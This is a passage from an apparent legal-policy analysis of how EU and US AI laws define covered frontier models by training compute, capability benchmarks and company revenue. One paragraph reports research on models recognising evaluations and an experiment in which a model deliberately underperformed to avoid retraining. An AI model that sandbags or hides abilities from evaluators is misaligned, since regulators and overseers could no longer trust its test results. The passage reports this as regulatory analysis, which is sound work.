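This procedure suits the evidence well because examiners can decide the easy cases from the compute figure, and in the hard ones the burden falls on the company, which has the test results. But rebuttal depends on whether a model is among the most advanced *at the time of notification*, and the Commission says explicitly that this is not a fixed level. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have had a weak case in 2023 and could have a strong one now. Two examiners who agree on the compute and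 the test scores could still disagree about how many models count as "the most advanced".

### What goes into the total

The American laws add up, in one total, the computing used for a model's first training run and for its developer's later changes, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. SB 1047 would instead have given fine-tuned models a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis.

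The Commission's rule for the 10^25 threshold is broader and includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission's guidelines also explain how to treat particular cases, which the American statutes don't do.

| Computing spent on | EU guidelines, 10^25 threshold | American statutes |
|---|---|---|
| The original training run | Count | Count |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
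| Generating private training data with a model | Count, including discarded data | Silent |
| Generating training data that anyone can access | Leave out | Silent |
| Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one | Leave out | Silent |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Leave out | Silent |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | Leave out | Silent |

The compute used to generate data counts even if the developer discards some of that data, because the developer had to generate it all to find the good data. If a model writes 100 practice answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute used to write all 100 counts toward the total. When a developer merges models, their totals are added, so two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each become one of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold.

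The Commission counts compute differently for the lower threshold. For a model without systemic risk, "training compute" covers only the operations that directly contribute to updating the weights. The same model can therefore have two correct totals, so an examiner who reads a figure in a company's file has to find out which total it is.

Compute also helps determine who is responsible for a model when one company modifies another's. As a rough rule, the Commission treats the modifier as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

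### Estimating compute from the model's design

An annex to the guidelines sets out two ways to estimate the total. The architecture-based method multiplies the size of the model by the amount of data. For many language models, the formula is:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*C* is the training compute, *P* is the number of parameters (mostly the weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: about two to run the text forward through the model, and about four to work backwards and calculate how to adjust the weights.

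Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is well over the European threshold and about a third of the American one. Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters took a similar amount, about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to an Austrian regulator's estimate in Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

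The amount of data matters as much as the size of the model. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22, below the lower European threshold. Another has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which puts it above the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23. Repeated text counts every time the model processes it. A third example was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so *D* is about 10 trillion.

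The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token, but many recent large models use only some of them. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model lists 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the European threshold. With all the parameters, it gives about 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The smaller figure is correct because the method is meant to count operations actually performed. An examiner who used the total parameter count would wrongly conclude that the model exceeds the threshold.

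### Estimating compute from the chips

The hardware-based method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*N* is the number of chips, *L* is how long they ran in seconds, *H* is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and *U* is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips actually achieved. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, with a peak speed of 10^15 and utilisation of 40%:

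20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25

If the number of chips changes during training, the developer does the sum for each period and adds the results.

Utilisation is the easiest number to get wrong. Common monitoring tools report "GPU utilisation" as the share of time a chip was busy with anything, which can be close to 100% even if the chip spends much of that time waiting for data. If someone put 95% into the formula instead of 40%, the result for the same run would be about 1.5 × 10^26, and the model would appear to be a frontier model under American law.

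Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. The Commission leaves these out of the total, but a developer's utilisation figure may include them. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work per parameter and token from about six operations to eight, so that figure could be a third too high. Peak speed also depends on precision, and many chips run about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so *H* has to be the peak speed for the precision the developer used.

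### When later training crosses 10^26

The 400-billion-parameter model started at 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Suppose its developer then trains it on another 5 trillion tokens of code and scientific text, and then runs a very large programme of reinforcement learning in which the model generates 20 trillion tokens of attempted solutions and is trained on them. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, so producing the attempts takes about 2 × *P* × *D* operations rather than 6 × *P* × *D*.

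| Stage | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Code and scientific text | 6 × 400 billion × 5 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| Learning from the attempts | 6 × 400 billion × 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| Generating the attempts | 2 × 400 billion × 20 trillion | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.12 × 10^26 |

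This is a frontier model in California only if the computing in the last row counts. The better reading is that it does, since the statute includes computing "for" reinforcement learning, which requires attempts to learn from. But the company could reply that the threshold covers only computing that "trained" the model, and that writing answers doesn't train it until the developer updates the weights. Nothing in the American laws settles this, but one more sentence would: "Computing used to generate data for training the model counts towards the total."

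A model can also cross the threshold late. In this example it passes 10^26 in the middle of reinforcement learning, perhaps a year after the original run and possibly after the developer has released an earlier version. The words "intends to use" in the California and New York laws partly address this problem. The Illinois law omits them, so a developer there has more room to argue that it is not covered until its total passes the threshold.

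### The records an examiner needs

An examiner who wants to check a developer's total needs five kinds of record:

- The model's configuration file, for the number of parameters and how many are active.
- Training logs for every stage, for the number of tokens.
- Logs of generated training data, including the data the developer threw away.
- Cluster logs, for the number and type of chips, the running times and the utilisation.
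- Cloud invoices or electricity bills, as a check that doesn't depend on the developer's own logs.

The two methods are most useful together. At the speed in the hardware example, the original run of the 400-billion-parameter model would have taken 52 days. If the invoices show 90 days, the examiner can ask about the other 38 days, enough for 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The chips may have been running evaluations or failed experiments, neither of which the Commission counts, or reinforcement learning that should have been added to the total but wasn't.

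Totals are approximate even when developers report them honestly. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports, so if the reported total is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be on either side of the European threshold. For example, a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 may be over the threshold even if its estimate was reasonable. The two significant figures in the notification seem slightly too precise given this margin. The Commission also expects developers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, which an examiner can test.

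The American statutes don't specify a method for calculating training compute or a margin of error, and they don't require developers to file the figure. A developer that calculates its total as 9.6 × 10^25 under its own reading of the law can conclude that it is not covered and tell no one. Outsiders can make rough estimates from chip purchases and the size of data centres, but these can't distinguish 9.6 × 10^25 from 1.12 × 10^26. It is therefore easy to agree on clear cases, but the evidence is weak near the threshold.

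### Where compute and danger come apart

The examiner may get the total exactly right and still learn little about what the model can do.

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. Suppose that each year, improvements halve the compute needed for some dangerous capability. A model that needs 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP to reach it today would need 8 × 10^25 next year, below the American threshold, and 2 × 10^25 in three years. DeepSeek's V3 was trained with a third of the compute that triggers the European presumption, yet in the company's own tests it performed about as well as leading American models of 2024 on many tasks.

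**Distillation.** A developer can train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens of private training text for a student with 20 billion parameters. Generating the text takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24. The Commission counts both, for a total of 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just under its threshold. It does not count the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP or more used to train the teacher, although much of the student's capability comes from the teacher.

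New York's original law covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendment removed that provision, and none of the three American laws now mentions distillation. A regulator could argue that a distilled model is a "material modification" of the model it was distilled from, but that argument looks weak because a distilled model usually has its own weights and often a different design.

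**Synthetic data.** Under the Commission's rules, the student's total falls from 9.2 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^24 if the training text is publicly accessible, even though the model is the same. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic text because such text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text, but this gives a developer near the threshold a way to reduce its total. Also, a company that buys text from another developer's model often doesn't know how many parameters that model has, so it can't work out how much compute was used to generate the text.

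**Reasoning at run time.** Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they often do better when they have more time. This computation happens after training, so it doesn't count toward training compute. Counting it would barely change the total, since a chain of 50,000 tokens from the 400-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10^16 operations, roughly a billionth of the original training run. A developer could let the model reason for ten times as long, or run a thousand copies as a team, and make it much more capable at finding software flaws without adding to its training compute.

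The gap for distillation is easier to close than the one for run-time reasoning. A drafter could close much of it by counting the teacher's training compute, or a share of it, toward the student's total, although that would bring in a great many small and harmless student models. Run-time reasoning is harder because the same model can use a little compute for one customer and a huge amount for another, and its training total doesn't reflect the difference.

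### How many models pass

Public counts are better for the low threshold than for the high ones. Around July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Epoch AI also listed more than 30 models above 10^25 by the middle of that year, but that count is now well out of date. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months.

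There is no reliable public count of models above the 10^26 threshold. Leading developers rarely publish training totals for their closed models, so outside figures are estimates. This complicates California's yearly review of its definitions, which has to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

### Compute as a first filter

The Commission concedes that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable option at present because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers also have to plan large training runs and allocate chips in advance, so they know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts.

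A high threshold also spares small companies. On chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour (a round number for illustration), that costs about $140 million, and a company that can afford it can also afford a safety team. Training with 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could manage, and the cost keeps falling as chips improve.

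Critics say this threshold no longer tracks dangerous capabilities. Digital Magazin argues that an efficient model trained with less compute can have more dangerous capabilities than a wasteful one just above the threshold. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

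Both complaints can be right, because they assume different purposes for the threshold. If it is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day, growing budgets make a fixed number cover too many models, and it should be raised. But the threshold may be meant to cover every model that could help cause a catastrophe, including older ones, since a biological weapon is just as deadly when the model that helped design it is two years behind the frontier. In that case, better methods make a fixed number cover too few models, and raising it makes the problem worse.

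The European definition of high-impact capabilities takes the first view, since it compares each model with the most advanced ones. The Act's own terms therefore strongly support raising the 10^25 threshold, as long as the Commission is willing to designate dangerous models below the new figure. The American laws are harder to place because they define catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, regardless of which models are most advanced, but apply that definition only to "frontier" models.

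Compute works best as a way to decide early who must test their models and keep records. Using it this way takes little effort, and a mistake means some unnecessary testing for a company. Compute is much less convincing as the *only* way a model can come under a law, as it is in all three states, because a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is then exempt, however much is known about it. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature accepts that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

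## Tests based on what a model can do

A law that defines models by capability, meaning what they can do and how well, can cover a dangerous model trained with little computing power. The US federal government, California and the European Union have all drafted such definitions, but only the EU's is in force. President Trump revoked the federal executive order, and California's legislature removed the capability clause from its bill before passing it.

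### The wordings so far

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" in two layers. The first described a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts, that performed at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The examples were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control by deception. A model also counted if someone could easily modify it to do these things, even if it had safeguards against misuse.

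The second layer, the interim compute threshold, was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Ranjit Singh explains in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues that the Department of Commerce's proposed rule also made reporting depend on compute. The revocation came on 20 January 2025. In practice, then, no examiner had to decide how well a model must perform to reach a "high level". That would have been difficult, because the description listed no tests and set no score, and the examiner would have had to test modified versions as well as the original.

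The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough computing that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a model trained above that threshold in 2024. Performance was to be measured with common benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so during 2024 nobody could look up the benchmark scores of a model above the threshold. To make the comparison, a developer would have had to estimate both how well its own unfinished model would do and how well a model above the threshold would do.

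The final bill dropped the clause and added a condition that training cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as the developer reasonably assessed them. Prices are much easier to check than expected performance, but they have little to do with danger. If the price of chip time halved, a training run that costs $140 million today would cost $70 million and fall outside the law, even though the model would be identical. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but changing the $100 million threshold would have required a new law.

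The European test of "high-impact capabilities" compares a model with the most advanced ones, and compute only creates a presumption. A provider whose model meets the definition must notify the Commission, whatever the compute. The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if the model's capabilities *or impact* are equivalent. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists seven criteria for this decision:

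- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
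- the number of registered end users

Because impact is an alternative to capability, the Commission could designate a very popular model that was well behind the best.

The European wording leaves two questions open. The first, raised in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), is whether every general-purpose model must be evaluated. Article 51 contains no such duty, so a company with a model below 10^25 may never run the tests that would show it has to notify. The second is whether capability alone is enough to put a model in the systemic-risk category. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must also present systemic risk as the Act separately defines it, since otherwise the category would include advanced models that pose no such risk, for example because their safeguards are near-perfect. The Commission's guidelines specifically exclude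 such safeguards from consideration.

A definition can also move with the frontier instead of fixing a level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those with performance "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability. It sets no fixed figure for compute or parameters, and its boundary moves as technology advances.

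Suppose the best score on an agreed test was 60 in January 2025 and 75 in January 2026. A model that scores 70 is a frontier model in January 2026, because it beats the best score of a year earlier. In January 2027 it no longer qualifies, because the score to beat is then 75, although the model is as capable and dangerous as before. Its status also depends on competitors' progress, which a company can't know when it starts training.

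A relative definition also requires someone to keep a ranking of models. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) names seven frontier models as of May 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large 3, but gives no score that would let an examiner check the list. It also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting their latest models to selected organisations because of the models' hacking ability, so outsiders may be unable to test the models that set the standard. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) compares relative definitions with the approval of generic drugs, which the US Food and Drug Administration judges by their similarity to drugs it has already approved. However, "the most advanced models" can change in a month, whereas an approved drug keeps the same composition for decades.

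| Wording | Who decides | When | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO 14110, description | Commerce, through conditions it never finished | Before or after training | Performance on dangerous tasks, including after modification |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | The developer, subject to a later lawsuit | Before training | Expected benchmark results |
| SB 1047, final | The developer, subject to a later lawsuit | Before training | Compute and cloud prices |
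| EU, high-impact capabilities | The provider, then the Commission | When the model meets the test, or the provider knows it will | Benchmarks and other technical methods |
| EU, designation | The Commission | At any time | The seven criteria |
| Within a year of the best | Whoever keeps the ranking | Repeatedly | Current scores of all leading models |

### Turning "competently" into a measurement

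The EU's definition of a general-purpose model is also a capability test, because it requires the model to perform a wide range of tasks "competently". The European Commission considers it infeasible to list the tasks, and its guidelines never explain "competently", as Stan Adams points out in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues.

The gap matters most for unusual models such as ESM3, a large protein model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3 meets many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk but may fall outside the law altogether, because it is unclear whether a biological model counts as general-purpose. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models. The lower threshold for biological data in EO 14110 avoided this problem because it applied whether or not a model was general-purpose.

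*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) sets out five steps for measuring competence, and any capability test has to go through them. It is an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre and doesn't represent official policy.

1. **Choose the tasks.** The study starts with 14 mental abilities and keeps four: attention and search, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. It draws on more than 16,000 existing test questions, each rated for how much of each ability it requires.
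2. **Fix a comparison group.** The study proposes to calibrate difficulty against people, so that one person in ten can solve a level 1 question and one in a thousand can solve a level 3 question. The choice of people matters a good deal, since a model could look competent at chemistry next to the general public and poor next to chemists. High levels are also impractical to check directly, because confirming that one person in 100,000 can solve a question would take about 100,000 people. The authors would estimate those levels from easier ones.
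3. **Set the tools and effort.** Every model gets the same tools and settings, and no human helps during the test.
4. **Score.** A model's level in each ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. The evaluator then averages the levels, or counts how many pass a minimum.
5. **State a confidence level.** The rule has to specify how sure the examiner must be that the true score is above the line. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that small differences near a threshold are hard to handle.

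The way of averaging hardly changed the results, but the threshold changed them a lot:

| Model | Average level | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 4.0 | Threshold 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion parameters | 3.68 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
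| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Burden and colleagues think a threshold of about 4.0 fits regulators' expectations, and they give GPT-4o as an example of a model that people would intuitively call general-purpose. But GPT-4o averages 3.90, so it would fail a threshold of exactly 4.0. Llama 3.1 would also fail, although its training compute was nearly four times the level at which the Act presumes *systemic risk*. A distilled model with 14 billion parameters would pass. Someone who wrote "competently" into a statute without calculating these scores would probably not have expected these results.

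### How sure an examiner can be

Suppose a law covers models that can complete at least 50% of a certain class of tasks, and a model passes 52 tasks in a test of 100. The 100 tasks are only a sample of the class, and a different 100 would probably give a different score. A common formula for the 95% range is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of tasks passed and *n* is the number of tasks. The result is 52% plus or minus about 10 points, or roughly 42% to 62%, so the model's true pass rate could easily be above or below the 50% threshold. To separate 52% from 50% at this level of confidence, the test would need about 2,400 tasks.

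A statute that specifies only "50%" therefore leaves open whether it covers a model whose range includes 50%. If the examiner must be confident that the model is above 50%, the whole range has to be above 50%, and the model needs to pass at least 60 of the 100 tasks. If the law covers every model that *might* be above 50%, 41 passes are enough. Requiring confidence makes sense before a fine, and the broader rule makes sense when the only consequence is more testing. The range is also wider than the formula suggests if the tasks resemble each other, since an examiner learns less from ten tasks about the same piece of software than from ten unrelated ones.

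### Capability indexes as legal triggers

Another study for the Joint Research Centre, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), combines several benchmarks into one index and compares each model with a reference model that the regulator chooses.

For a demonstration, they ran 33 models on four tests: MMLU-Pro (academic multiple-choice questions), GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions), the hardest level of MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of scores that best captures the differences between models. With each score written as a fraction, the index is:

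2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

They picked GPT-4o as the reference model for illustration, and its index of 0.993 became the threshold.

| Model | Rank out of 33 | Index | High-impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 1.827 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 0.993 | Yes (the reference) |
| Mistral Large | 10 | 0.942 | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 13 | 0.523 | No |
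| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | −2.658 | No |

The index and the European compute threshold give different results for two of these models. DeepSeek-V3 is below the compute threshold but passes the index comfortably, while Llama 3.1 is well above the threshold but fails the index. This is good evidence that compute can be a poor guide to relative capability, at least on these four tests.

A few test answers can decide whether a model passes. Mistral Large would have passed with four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond, which has 198 questions. The choice of reference model matters even more. Nine models passed with GPT-4o as the reference, but only two would have passed with OpenAI's o1-preview. By July 2025, the authors thought a stronger reference than GPT-4o would be more realistic. The formula doesn't determine which reference to use, so a regulator would still have to decide which models count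 as "the most advanced".

The paper tests the method by adding random errors to the scores and removing benchmarks, and concludes that it is robust enough for practical use. In most of these tests the order of the models changed little. After MMLU-Pro was dropped, for example, about 96% of all pairs of models stayed in the same order. These results support using the method to rank models, but they are weaker support for using it in a law, because the pairs that switch are likely to be close together, and companies will argue about the models close to the threshold.

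### Tests that wear out or mislead

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Hobbhahn and colleagues would replace a test when the top three models are all within one percentage point of the ceiling. Even this rule requires judgment, because if 4% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model may score only 96%, and the test will never look saturated unless the regulator lowers the ceiling. Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected in 2025 that HumanEval was saturated, and they recommend updating the tests, thresholds and instructions every six months.

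Results also depend on how much effort testers put into getting them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, came 31st, while V3 came fifth. R1 ranked lower because it kept running out of its token allowance before submitting an answer, not because it was a worse model. The study proposes to save money by testing in stages and stopping if a model scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro. R1 scored 49.9% in the faulty run, so an examiner following that procedure would have cleared it at the first stage.

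A law that covers models able to "complete" a task needs to specify how many tries the model gets. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, it has an 89% chance of solving the task at least once in ten tries. An attacker who can check whether an attack worked will try again after a failure, so testing a single attempt understates the danger of that kind of misuse.

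Companies have a reason to score badly when a high score brings duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban developers from training on the test questions to raise or lower their scores, and would rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations. They also expect reputation to help, since customers may avoid a model with poor results. That is plausible for mathematics and programming, but a low score in weapon design won't put customers off. If the regulator gets a much better result using the company's stated method, the regulator's result would count. Disputes where the regulator gets a better result by using a better method are harder to settle and would need their own rule.

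A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In experiments that Apollo Research published in December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of multiplication problems right in ordinary conditions but only 34% after reading that a high score would lead to training that removed its arithmetic skills. The setting was artificial, but a legal threshold also attaches consequences to a high score. A high score is therefore stronger evidence than a low one, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one, unless it has seen the answers.

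Even an accurate, honestly reported score may measure the wrong thing. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the EU's rules. They found a severe mismatch between what the benchmarks test and what matters under the rules. An index built from popular benchmarks could therefore rank models correctly by general ability but reveal little about whether any of them could escape human control.

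### Defining models by risk

A drafter could define the category by risk instead of general capability. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the law could then exclude highly capable but demonstrably safe models. But risk is even harder to measure than capability, because it also depends on who uses the model, what tools they connect to it and which safeguards are in place.

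Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes combining a capability trigger with safety benchmarks that check for particular harms, because high capability doesn't always mean high risk and a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. One existing benchmark, AILuminate, measures how well a model resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers. Some of its prompts are private to make cheating harder. To limit costs, Vanschoren would require the expensive safety tests only for models that pass a capability threshold or that companies will use in high-risk fields.

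Safety benchmarks are awkward to use for deciding which models a law covers. If a law covered only models that fail a safety test, a developer could avoid it by training its model to refuse the test's dangerous requests. The developer would then have no duty to keep the refusals working, and an outsider who obtained the weights might be able to remove the refusals with further training. Under EO 14110 and the Commission's guidelines, safeguards don't affect which models are covered, which avoids this problem. Safety results are more useful as evidence later, when an examiner judges whether a company already under the law has done enough.

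### Defining models by unfamiliarity

Part of the case for regulating frontier models is that nobody fully knows what they can do. A definition can therefore separate models that regulators understand from those they don't. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls this an "epistemic" element and finds a precedent in the Toxic Substances Control Act. The US Environmental Protection Agency keeps an inventory of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States. Any chemical that isn't in the inventory is "new", however ordinary it is, and a company can't manufacture it without first submitting it to the agency for review.

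This test works very well for examiners because they only have to check a list. In an AI version, a model might count as unfamiliar until the regulator adds it to a register, after receiving a full set of test results and a year of incident reports. Heavier duties would apply until then. The developer would know before training that these duties apply, since every model that doesn't exist yet is unfamiliar.

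The chemical inventory lists substances that someone has made, whether or not anyone has shown them to be safe, so asbestos never counted as "new". An AI register would need a real standard for adding models, or it would exempt dangerous models merely because they were familiar. The category of unfamiliar models would also be far too broad on its own, because it would include every student's small experimental model, so it would need a compute threshold or something similar. A chemical can be identified by its fixed structure, but a developer may update a model every few weeks, so the register would have to specify when an update makes a model unfamiliar again.

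### How long a capability test lasts

Supporters argue that capability tests stay accurate for longer than compute tests. The number of models above a fixed compute figure is growing. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado and Sexton both want the federal government to maintain a capability-based definition, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government. Neither proposes an actual test, though designing one is the hard part.

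The argument holds for the wording but is much weaker for the measurements behind it. The phrase "high-impact capabilities" could stay in the AI Act for twenty years, but Hobbhahn and colleagues expect to revise their tests every six months, and Burden and colleagues designed their method to last about two years. The figure of 10^26, despite its faults, has been in use since 2023.

A test that checks for one fixed ability stays useful longer than one that ranks models. Once a test is saturated, meaning that new models all score near the maximum, an examiner can no longer use it to tell which model is ahead. But a test of whether a model can guide a non-expert through a particular dangerous procedure still works when every new model passes, because each pass shows that the model has the ability, which is what the examiner needs to establish. A drafter who wants a lasting capability test should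 therefore choose a specific dangerous task and a fixed level of success, and avoid comparisons with "the most advanced models".

Capability tests have a timing problem, whatever tasks they use. An examiner usually can't measure a capability until the developer has trained the model, and by then the developer may be using the model internally or thieves may have copied it. Forecasts don't yet solve this problem. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe predicting capability from training scale as "still elusive". A law could require tests during training, for example each time the total compute doubles, much as some companies test against their own capability thresholds. The developer would then learn of a dangerous ability partway through a run, though an ability that appeared just after one test could go unnoticed until the next.

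The two kinds of test therefore work best in sequence, with compute as the first filter and the capability test results determining who takes on the heaviest duties. To cover capable models below the compute threshold, regulators also need the power to designate individual models, as the Commission can, and officials with enough access and skill to find them.

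## Which companies, models and versions are covered

Compute and capability tests apply to models, but the duties fall on companies. Companies often change their models and may use them internally for months before anyone outside sees them. An examiner therefore also has to decide which company is responsible for a model, when a changed model counts as a new one, and which uses the rules cover.

### The chain of definitions

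The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) imposes its full set of duties on a company only if four definitions apply in turn. The company's model must be a *foundation model* and then a *frontier model*, and the company must be a *frontier developer* and then a *large* one. Compute and revenue figures largely settle the last three, but the definition of a foundation model has no numerical threshold. It requires a broad training data set, a design aimed at "generality of output", and the ability to adapt to many distinctive tasks.

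*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* uses the same chain of definitions, and the Illinois version differs only slightly.

If a model isn't a foundation model, the examiner doesn't need to check the numerical thresholds. Suppose a drug company with $20 billion in revenue uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model on DNA and protein sequences. The company is above both thresholds, but the model may be too narrow to be a foundation model. Its training data is all of one kind, though it might come from millions of species. Designing a protein and predicting the effect of a mutation could count as two distinctive tasks or as two versions of the same one. If the examiner decides that the model is too narrow, it isn't a frontier model, and the company has no duties for it.

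"Generality of output" raises a different problem because the definition covers only models *designed* for it. A developer could say that it designed a model only to write software, even if the model also answers questions about chemistry. The examiner would then need design documents and internal plans as well as test results.

The vague words in the definition of a foundation model matter most for large specialised models, including biological ones, some of which could be dangerous. They matter little for the leading chatbots, which are foundation models on any reading. A drafter could borrow from the European indicator and presume that any model above the compute threshold is a foundation model unless its developer proves that it is narrow. The developer has the best evidence about this.

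### The $500 million test

Most of SB 53's requirements apply only when both the model and the company exceed their thresholds, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out. A committee added the revenue threshold late, setting it at $100 million to avoid overburdening small start-ups, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The legislature then raised it to $500 million to answer the bill's opponents, according to a later Assembly analysis. New York originally defined its large developers by compute but switched to California's revenue test in the 2026 amendment, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

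The test counts all of a company's revenue, not only its revenue from AI. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* makes this point in criticising the exemption for smaller developers. A supermarket chain that trained one frontier model would be a large frontier developer from the start, but a laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would not, because investment isn't revenue.

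Using the previous calendar year's revenue also delays coverage of fast-growing companies. Suppose a frontier developer has revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027. It is not "large" at any time in 2027, even if it passes $500 million in August and releases its most powerful model in September. It becomes large on 1 January 2028 and needs a published framework immediately, since SB 53 has no grace period. By contrast, the engrossed bill from the Illinois General Assembly delays the duty to hire an auditor until 90 days after a company first qualifies, or until 1 January 2028 if that is later.

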